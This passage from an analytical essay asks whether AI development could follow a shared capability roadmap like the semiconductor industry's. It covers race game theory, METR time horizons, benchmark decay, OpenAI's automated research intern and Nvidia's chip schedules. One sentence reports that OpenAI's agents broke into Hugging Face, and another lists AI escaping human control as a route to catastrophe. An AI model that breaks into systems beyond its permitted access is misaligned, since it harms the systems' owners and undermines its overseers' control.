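Supporters of racing can also answer the objection that speed is dangerous. Safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may need them as assistants, so slower AI progress could also slow safety research. AGI could also cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone those benefits.

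Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply on two fronts. They argue first that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, because there are several separate ways for it to end in catastrophe. AI might escape human control, but someone might also misuse an AI that works perfectly, or a state that is losing might start a war to stop the winner. Technical safety research addresses only the first of these, and political solutions take time that a race does not allow. Second, they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A small lead might not be enough, and rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. They revise the payoffs step by step:

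| Payoff to one state | Races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the added dangers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the sense that racing is no longer better in every case. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), which is more unless p is 1. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. They warn readers not to rely heavily on the exact numbers, but this result depends only on the order of the payoffs.

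Their conclusion therefore depends on two further claims. The first is that a state's own choice affects its rival's. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival has a 60 per cent chance of holding back if the state holds back and a 20 per cent chance if it races. Holding back is then worth 1.8 (3 × 0.6) and racing 1.4 (3 × 0.2 + 0.8), so the state should hold back. This works only if the rival can see the choice and still has time to respond. The second claim is that states can change the payoffs through agreements with monitoring and penalties. If a penalty reduced the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, a state should hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same.

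The case for racing is strongest if the rival is certain to race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that scenario, which they consider unrealistic. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI yet, because governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved freely between labs and countries.

Supporters and opponents of an AI race both have reasons to be wary of a shared capability roadmap. For those who want to win, it gives useful information to a rival. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, the danger would be that an ambitious roadmap convinces each competitor that the other is racing, and so leads both to race.

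### Safety roadmaps in the same models

A safety roadmap looks better in most of these models because it could change labs' payoffs as well as their beliefs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team loses a point of performance for each point of safety. If shared research halved that loss, the effect would be the same as doubling the importance of capability. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster would fall from 33 to 8 per cent if teams knew only their own capability, and from 42 to 23 per cent if they knew everything. The roadmap would have to produce protections that reduce performance less, and the labs would have to share them.

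Faster safety research also makes cooperation easier in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and the risk of disaster is constant and fairly low whenever AI is ahead of safety. With the profit figures from the earlier illustration, firms earn 0.42 by racing together and 0.40 by keeping pace with safety, so they race. If a safety roadmap raised the speed of safety research to three-quarters of the maximum, firms would still earn 0.42 by racing but would earn 0.44 by keeping pace. They would then have a reason to hold back if they trusted each other. But racing would remain an equilibrium, and Fudenberg and Koh find that it can remain one even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

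Labs may also leave safety work to one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if several labs were running dangerous systems. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If the two contribute equally to safety and are bitter enemies, the safety level they choose can fall to half of what it would be if only the winner's precautions mattered. A safety roadmap could list each lab's share of the work, but a lab would still save effort by doing less than its share.

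Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a more basic difficulty, which is that much safety research aims to find out whether a model is dangerous, and this is of little use if the developer cannot stop. They borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as AI capability stays below the level that current safety methods can handle. Tests show when AI is about to cross that level, and someone then has to hold it back. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next. A roadmap for safety alone would therefore do less than one that allowed each step in capability only after a specified protection worked.

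A leader could also share a roadmap in exchange for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions the pact enforces itself, because each side does better by keeping to it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. This suggests that labs should include safety methods and useful applications in a shared roadmap but leave out the steps that would bring a laggard to the frontier.

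All of these models represent capability as a single number, and those in which labs try to keep pace with safety represent safety as another number on the same scale. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know exactly how far AI is ahead of safety. Real labs would have to measure both and agree on the result before they could tell whether any lab was early.

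## Whether AI capability can be measured and forecast well enough for a roadmap

Chipmakers could tell whether a node was early because each node was defined by a length. Until the mid-1990s, the length of a transistor's gate, which switches the current, was about the same as half the spacing between neighbouring wires on the chip. The journalist Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that this shared number became the name of the node.

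Any company in the supply chain could use that length to work out its own specification. Makers of resist-coating machines, for example, used it to calculate how much error their machines could acceptably add to a line. An AI roadmap would need a measure of capability that could be used in the same way, and reasonably accurate forecasts of it. In the chip roadmaps, both the measure and the forecasts were worse than one might expect.

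### How the node stopped being a length

In the mid-1990s chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than wires, because shorter gates switch faster, and node names stopped matching gate lengths. Transistors at the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. When Intel introduced a new transistor design at its 22-nanometre node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometres long, half the wire spacing was 40 nanometres, and the silicon fins that carried the current were 8 nanometres wide. Gargini told Moore that the node number had "by then absolutely no meaning". Chipmakers kept lowering it anyway. Gwennap, in *Nanometer Nonsense*, complains that both leading foundries let customers describe 5-nanometre technology as 4-nanometre.

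Gargini's proposed replacement lists the smallest distance between gates, the smallest distance between wires, and the number of layers of transistors. For 5-nanometre chips, these were 48 nanometres, 36 nanometres and one layer. Multiplying the two distances gives 1,728 square nanometres, a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor could occupy, whereas a square with 5-nanometre sides would cover 25 square nanometres.

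A group of academics preferred to count transistors, memory cells and the connections between them per square millimetre. Intel's chief technology officer liked the idea of measuring the whole system but doubted that any single number could measure how good a node is. An executive at the memory maker Micron said the most important measure for memory was still the cost per bit. So the chip industry had a physical unit that everyone accepted only while each generation of transistors was a smaller copy of the one before.

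### How wrong a useful roadmap can be

The 1992 roadmap dates from before most of this drift, so its nearer columns are easy to score. The table also gives the dates from MicroTech 2000, the government plan that the roadmap replaced:

| Feature size (nanometres) | MicroTech 2000 (1991) | 1992 roadmap | Production began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
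| 120 (130 in practice) | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |
| 100 (90 in practice) | not covered | 2007 | about 2004 |

The roadmap's date was right for the first generation, one year too late for the second, two for the third and three for the fourth. Companies kept to two-year steps after 2001, so they reached the node named 45 nanometres in 2007, when the roadmap had predicted 100 nanometres. Judged by node names, the roadmap was wrong by more than two generations.

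Most of the error came from one wrong assumption, that a generation would take three years. The order of the sizes was right. MicroTech 2000's dates, which were for samples and early production, were one or two years too early. For the two smallest sizes it covered, however, the dates chip companies achieved were closer to MicroTech 2000's than to the companies' own projections.

The size of the error also depends on the unit. According to Spencer and Seidel, the 1994 roadmap forecast 70 nanometres for 2010, which implies about 62 nanometres for 2011 at the roadmap's own rate of shrinkage. Going by its name, Intel's 2011 node was nearly three generations ahead of that forecast, but going by its wire spacing, it was little more than one generation ahead.

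Suppliers could tolerate such errors because they relied mainly on the columns for the nearest years. The 1992 roadmap was exact three years ahead. Its forecast for six years ahead was off by a year, but by then two new editions had replaced it.

### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the AI measure most like a physical length, in that two people with the same records should arrive at the same count. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of words or word fragments in the training text.

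Scaling laws connect the size of a training run to the result. Researchers train a series of smaller models, record each one's loss (how badly it predicts the next word fragment) and fit an equation such as:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that remains however large both become. The other letters are fitted constants. If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term (10^−0.3 ≈ 0.5). A lab can use the curve to predict a large model's loss before training it.

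But the equation predicts only the loss, and forecasters still have to work out which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Better algorithms also get more out of the same compute. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites a study of several fields in which algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as hardware. If those were the only two causes, a table of hardware alone would have missed between a third and a half of the improvement.

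The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Sales figures do not measure how much of that computing power goes into any one training run.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by how long the same work would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone.

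Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrived at the figure with the 228 software tasks it was using in early 2026. Engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29 per cent of the tasks it lacked valid measurements and used an expert's figure instead. METR also ran each model several times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

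log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are fitted constants. When p is one-half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. If a is 4.2 and b is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For an 80 per cent chance of success, it falls to about 26 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had similar horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent.

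An average success rate of 50% can hide large differences between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

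The most obvious weakness is that METR keeps running out of hard tasks. In early 2026 it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress at the rate METR was then measuring. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that models had nearly exhausted even its expanded set of tasks, and in May it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks.

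Equal proportional increases in task length also don't mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into hours and rescaled the result, it almost matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good measure of skill at METR's tasks but not of time.

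A moderate error in the human task times used to calculate METR's time horizons would do little harm to a roadmap. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The same reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

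Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the doubling time. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A planner starting from a horizon of 5 hours would have expected the horizon to reach a working year of 2,000 hours in 3.9 years at the first rate and 3.1 years at the second.

The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained and a computer can score them. Labs can train models on similar problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct solutions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about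 18 months of progress at the current doubling rate, and more if performance on real work is improving more slowly, as Naam finds. The comparison is his own, and the companies' staff may give models a very different mix of tasks from METR's.

METR also tested models' judgment by asking them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. It would be hard to set dates for a roadmap's targets using grades like these, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

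### The Epoch index and the short life of benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. It uses a statistical method from school examinations to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. A model that does well on hard tests gets a high score even without results on easy ones, so the index can continue when old tests are no longer used.

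Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, up from the previous best of 169, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress at that rate.

A score of 174, however, has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian present this as a trade-off for combining so many tests. Epoch's staff also gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from their own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the staff would expect of an employee.

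Single benchmarks are easier to interpret but soon wear out:

| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar reasoning puzzles) | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (November 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | about 75% (August 2025) | OpenAI stopped relying on it (February 2026) |

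The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of puzzle environments and reported that people could solve all of them and leading models almost none. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The choice of setup changed the score by 30 percentage points, so whether the model met a target of "90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" would have depended on the setup used.

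The early figure for Humanity's Last Exam comes from the paper that introduced it, by Phan and colleagues (2025), and the later figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The later model had tools, which may account for part of the gain. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned that test because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the scoring programs OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. A committee that had built a five-year table on any of these tests would have had to replace the test within two years.

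### Whether any measure tells people what to build

Of these measures, only training compute works as a specification for suppliers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a roadmap called for a training run of 10²⁷ operations within 100 days, using chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run would need about 290,000 chips, and at a kilowatt each they would draw about 290 megawatts. A chipmaker, a power company and a builder of data centres could each plan from such a target, but they still would not know what the finished model could do.

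A target such as "a one-month time horizon by next December" describes something that buyers and governments care about, but it does not tell anyone what to build. A chip designer cannot work out the necessary memory from it, and a researcher cannot tell whether the obstacle is data, training methods or the model's ability to notice its own mistakes. In semiconductors, a target length could serve both purposes because Dennard's rule linked a transistor's size to its speed and power. Scaling laws provide a similar rule for a model's loss, but there is none for the work a model can do.

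A capability roadmap in METR's units would therefore contain only the equivalent of the chip table's top row. Labs would have to write the rows beneath it from their own knowledge of what limits their models.

### How far ahead forecasts hold

Brundage's review found that short-term technology forecasts are generally more accurate than long-term ones, and numerical forecasts more accurate than qualitative ones. Recent forecasts of AI benchmark results are both short-term and numerical, but some have overestimated progress and others have underestimated it.

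In early 2025, some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours. In the scenario *AI 2027*, models score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that actual models had reached only 75 per cent, up from about 64 per cent when the scenario appeared.

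A year later, a forecast was too low instead of too high. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks the best estimate was already 12 hours, and by November it was about a working week. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

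Measured in time, as errors in the chip roadmaps are, these forecasts were off by roughly three to eight months, though they looked less than a year ahead. The 1992 chip roadmap was off by one year after six years.

Forecasts of broader milestones are less stable. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, tries to predict when AI could replace a leading company's human researchers. In August 2026, the forecaster in the group who expected this soonest gave an even chance of it happening before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters now thought it was likely to happen in 2027.

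The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A step that used to take three years would take 12 months at the top of that range and about 28 at the bottom. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside forecasters could not use it to narrow the range.

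This record supports dated targets about a year ahead for software tasks that a computer can check, provided someone revises the targets every few months. It gives little support for a fifteen-year table of targets, and there is hardly a trend to extend for work that depends on judgment.

### Whether a published trend line becomes a target

People in the chip industry have chosen measures for their effect on behaviour. The academics who proposed counting transistors, memory cells and connections wanted a number that would rise with progress and had no natural end, partly because they thought the shrinking node number was putting students off the field. AI researchers design benchmarks for a similar reason. Brundage observed in 2015 that research on evaluation generally aimed at "driving additional progress" on particular tests.

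METR's chart is prominent enough to influence labs. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting it repeatedly. Progress should have settled near the published rate if labs treated the trend line as a pace to keep, but it sped up. By ryan_greenblatt's figures, the doubling time was about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The acceleration began before METR published the chart in March 2025. However, chipmakers also moved faster than their published dates, so a faster pace does not rule out some influence.

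If labs were targeting the chart, their models would probably improve faster on METR's kind of task than on real work, and Naam finds such a gap widening between June and October 2026. The evidence does not show whether targeting the chart caused the gap, because the same gap would appear if labs had never seen the chart and simply trained their models on tasks whose results a computer can check, which is the easiest kind of training.

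The chart's effect is easier to see outside the labs. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. They presume that it also persuaded investors of AI's future returns. If it did, the chart has helped to increase both funding for the AI race and opposition to it.

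## Capability schedules that AI companies, suppliers and researchers have published

METR's chart records what AI models have already done, while OpenAI has published target dates for what its own models will do. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first goal.

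Chip designers and groups of researchers have published plans for AI too. The plans differ most in whether anyone outside the organisation that wrote them could act on them.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI defined both goals loosely at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Pachocki described the intern as a system that would significantly speed up human research, and the researcher as a fully autonomous system that could run its own projects. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that Altman called the dates "plausible" in the livestream. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes a post in which he wrote that "we may totally fail at this goal".

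Pachocki gave a firmer definition of the intern in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (March 2026), saying that people should be able to give it tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI used much the same standard when it announced its success in September, so it did not invent the definition after seeing the result. But the September version added that the tasks would be "well-defined" and that a human would direct the work.

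OpenAI's goal for 2028 has become easier to meet. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) wrote that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its own researchers. This would not require the fully autonomous system they had described eight months earlier.

Much of the evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the post that announced the intern, is about how heavily researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

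For 100 researchers working eight hours each, a ratio of 3.1 means 2,480 hours of agents running. An agent that spends eight hours failing at a task adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours succeeding. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The increase in spending is also very recent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the median researcher's daily spending stayed at roughly $150 to $165 into July, then nearly quadrupled by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

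OpenAI also measured whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, which is closer to the definition of an intern. It used another AI system to classify the results, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't contradict its claim. But a task of "a few days" is several times as long, and agents needed more steering on more complex tasks.

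OpenAI acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. In a hypothetical case, researchers spend 60 per cent of their time writing code and running experiments, and the rest deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents make the first part five times faster, the whole job takes 0.6 ÷ 5 + 0.4 = 0.52 of the original time, so research goes less than twice as fast. OpenAI's researchers still do most of the deciding, and high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what agents write. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

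As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The ITRS counted a technology as having arrived only once a second company was also producing it. OpenAI's goal had no such outside condition, and its definition did not say how often the intern had to succeed. An intern that completes one in five well-defined three-day tasks might satisfy it, as might one that completes nine in ten.

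Outside researchers have mostly tested something closer to the 2028 goal. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls this kind of work an unresolved bottleneck, but says AI may be able to improve itself without it. OpenAI could therefore be right about its intern and still be a long way from an automated researcher. But if the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 is right, OpenAI's published date is too late, as many of the chip roadmap's dates were.

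The dates seem to have mattered inside OpenAI, where Altman called the two goals the "core thrust" of the research programme. The company still paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it announced the intern on schedule. In an essay published the same day as the announcement, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds some tension between this hope and Pachocki's argument that smarter models are needed quickly to build defences.

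OpenAI set its goals without rival labs, so its 2028 target shows what OpenAI intends but does not commit the other labs to anything. OpenAI does hope its data will help the field develop shared measurement standards, and it thinks the law should require every company to publicly track its progress in automating AI research.

### Two roadmaps from researchers

An attempt to bring AI roadmaps together began in Prague a decade earlier. Marek Rosa, whose studio makes the video game *Space Engineers*, put $10 million of his own money into GoodAI, a company that aimed to develop general AI "as fast as possible". *GoodAI One Year Later* (Rosa, 2016) proposed an independent institute that would collect different groups' roadmaps, translate them into a common language and show where they agreed. Research groups could then see which problems remained unsolved.

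Unlike a chip roadmap, GoodAI's own roadmap gave no dates for its stages, so readers could not tell whether the company was behind schedule. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) describes five stages. The first comes before anyone has written any code. In the second, the system has a few built-in skills, such as the ability to learn gradually. It learns simple general skills from a teacher in the third, learns language and more complex skills in the fourth, and reaches human level in the fifth. Rosa and Feyereisl admit that it was unclear how to evaluate general AI as a whole.

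The AI Roadmap Institute opened in December 2016 with two aims that were hard to reconcile. GoodAI's *Events* lists a session in Berlin on 10 May 2017 called "How to get to general AI fast?" Less than three weeks later, the institute held a workshop in Prague on how to stop AI development from becoming a race.

Six people took part in the Prague workshop, four of them from GoodAI. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) describes the "roadmaps" they used, which were diagrams of possible futures. One began with a hypothetical first company to develop AGI and traced the choices open to it, governments and other actors, using colours to mark good and bad outcomes. The participants found that such diagrams depend heavily on how soon people expect AGI. To handle this, they suggested, for example, basing a roadmap on a 25 per cent chance of AGI within 15 years and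 a 75 per cent chance that it would take between 15 and 400 years. Such a range may help with thinking about policy, but it is too wide for a supplier to plan a product around.

They also worried that if developers kept announcing that AGI was near and it didn't arrive, people might stop believing them and be unprepared when it did. The workshop's most concrete suggestion was a kind of "AI safety helpline" that would let any developer get advice anonymously, without revealing what it was working on.

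GoodAI then offered prizes for ideas on avoiding a race. Rosa (2018) reports in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that 59 entries arrived in three months and six of them shared $15,000. The judges concluded that none was a complete and robust solution. Rosa planned another round with concrete measures of performance, but his biography on the same site now describes work on games and autonomous drones. GoodAI went back to planning its own research, and its *Roadmap* for 2021/22 covers only work by its staff and the researchers it funded.

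The institute brought some outsiders together. For example, two Microsoft employees attended a related workshop in Berlin in June 2018, according to GoodAI's *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018). But its advisers were mostly academics, and the leading developers had no common need to bring them together, like the need for machines that SEMATECH's members shared.

The other community roadmap had more support. In 2018 the Computing Community Consortium, which organises long-term planning for US computer science, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, began a plan for the next 20 years, drawing on three workshops and a public meeting. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) set three priorities for AI systems: combining different abilities, working well with people,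 and learning in a way that lets them recognise how uncertain they are.

Most of the recommendations concerned funding and institutions. Gil and Selman wanted national research centres with funding for a decade, each supporting about 100 academics, 200 engineers and 500 students. They also wanted laboratories in places such as hospitals and schools, shared data and software, and a series of public challenges to direct research. They argued that industry had the data, the computers and many of the best researchers, but concentrated on near-term practical results.

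The roadmap was therefore closer to a funding proposal than to a timetable. Such a roadmap can still lead to funding. The Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* credits a 2009 robotics roadmap with helping to launch a federal robotics programme two years later. In AI, the National Science Foundation opened its first national research institutes in 2020. They resemble the proposed centres but are much smaller, at about $20 million each over five years. Even if all of that went to the 200 engineers, it would come to only $20,000 a year for each. The foundation was already planning the institutes when the AI roadmap appeared, so the roadmap may have had little to do with them.

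The 2019 roadmap was a less useful guide to where AI was heading. None of its three priorities was to train much larger models with much more computing power, which is how companies made most of their progress in the following years. OpenAI's 2025 schedule assumed that this approach would continue to work. If a shared roadmap had directed most of the field's money towards the 2019 priorities, it might have slowed progress by being wrong. Companies were free to ignore the 2019 roadmap, and they did not depend on the funders it addressed.

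### Dates for chips, memory and power

AI hardware is more like the semiconductor case because separate firms have to be ready at the same time. Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier labs use. At its developer conference in March 2025, it announced its planned releases through 2028: Blackwell Ultra for the second half of 2025, Rubin for the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

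Each date comes with specifications. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Rubin uses a new generation of this memory, and Rubin Ultra uses an improved version. If a memory maker needs the same 12 to 24 months that Allan gave for chipmaking tools, it would have to have its equipment ready for Rubin Ultra between the second half of 2025 and the second half of 2026, so it would have to start before Rubin had been proven in use.

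Packaging firms, which mount the processor and memory together, can plan from the same announcement. Nvidia said Rubin Ultra would combine four large processor chips in one package, compared with two in Rubin. Packaging firms therefore need machines that can handle a much larger assembly, and more of them to produce the same number of packages.

Builders of data centres mainly need to know how much power each rack will use. Nvidia said a full rack of Rubin Ultra would use 600 kilowatts, compared with about 120 for a rack of the first Blackwell chips. A hall with 100 megawatts for computing could power about 830 of the older racks but only about 170 of the newer ones. The builder has to deliver five times as much power to each newer rack and remove five times as much heat from it. A company that learned this only when the chips arrived might have to rebuild the hall.

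Nvidia's schedule is one company's plan, so a mistake by Nvidia affects every firm that follows it. In 2024 Nvidia had to change part of the Blackwell design because too few of the chips worked, and large-scale production began about a quarter later than planned. A shared roadmap would not have prevented the mistake, but the ITRS usually described what a generation of chips would require without depending on one company's design.

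AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, also publishes its dates, and in the same week of June 2024 both companies presented plans to release a new generation every year. Neither needed a joint committee to match the other's pace. Memory makers kept pace with one another in much the same way before the semiconductor roadmaps, although AMD and Nvidia can also see each other's plans.

The underlying technology still has a shared roadmap, covering microelectronics and packaging, which the chipmakers' Semiconductor Research Corporation published in 2023 and revised in 2025. Companies, universities and government laboratories wrote it together, much as they did the ITRS, but with more emphasis on packaging, energy use and complete systems. The roadmap is probably most useful to people planning research for the 2030s, since a memory maker preparing for 2027 can get more exact figures from Nvidia.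 Researchers published a ten-year plan for AI and hardware in March 2026, but it is too new to judge.

### Contracts in place of a roadmap

Suppliers to the chip industry had a date for 300-millimetre machines but no guarantee that anyone would buy them, so some were left waiting for customers. A long contract reduces this risk for the supplier, because a customer that has promised to pay bears some of the loss if it changes its mind.

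Some AI contracts also contain schedules. In October 2025 AMD announced that OpenAI would install six gigawatts of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, in stages that depend partly on how many chips OpenAI has installed. OpenAI therefore gains from keeping to the plan, and AMD has a stronger reason to reserve memory and manufacturing capacity than it would from a published date alone.

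Announcements of planned spending are much less reliable than contracts. When OpenAI published its research goals, Altman described commitments of about $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. He hoped eventually to build a gigawatt every week for about $20 billion each, or about $1 trillion a year. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* reports that the company later reduced its plan to about $600 billion through 2030. The two totals may cover different periods, but a supplier that had expanded to meet the original figure would have reason to worry about the lower one.

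Anthropic's commitments are similarly large. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports about $895 billion of future spending commitments in the company's securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would take in the same amount in about two years.

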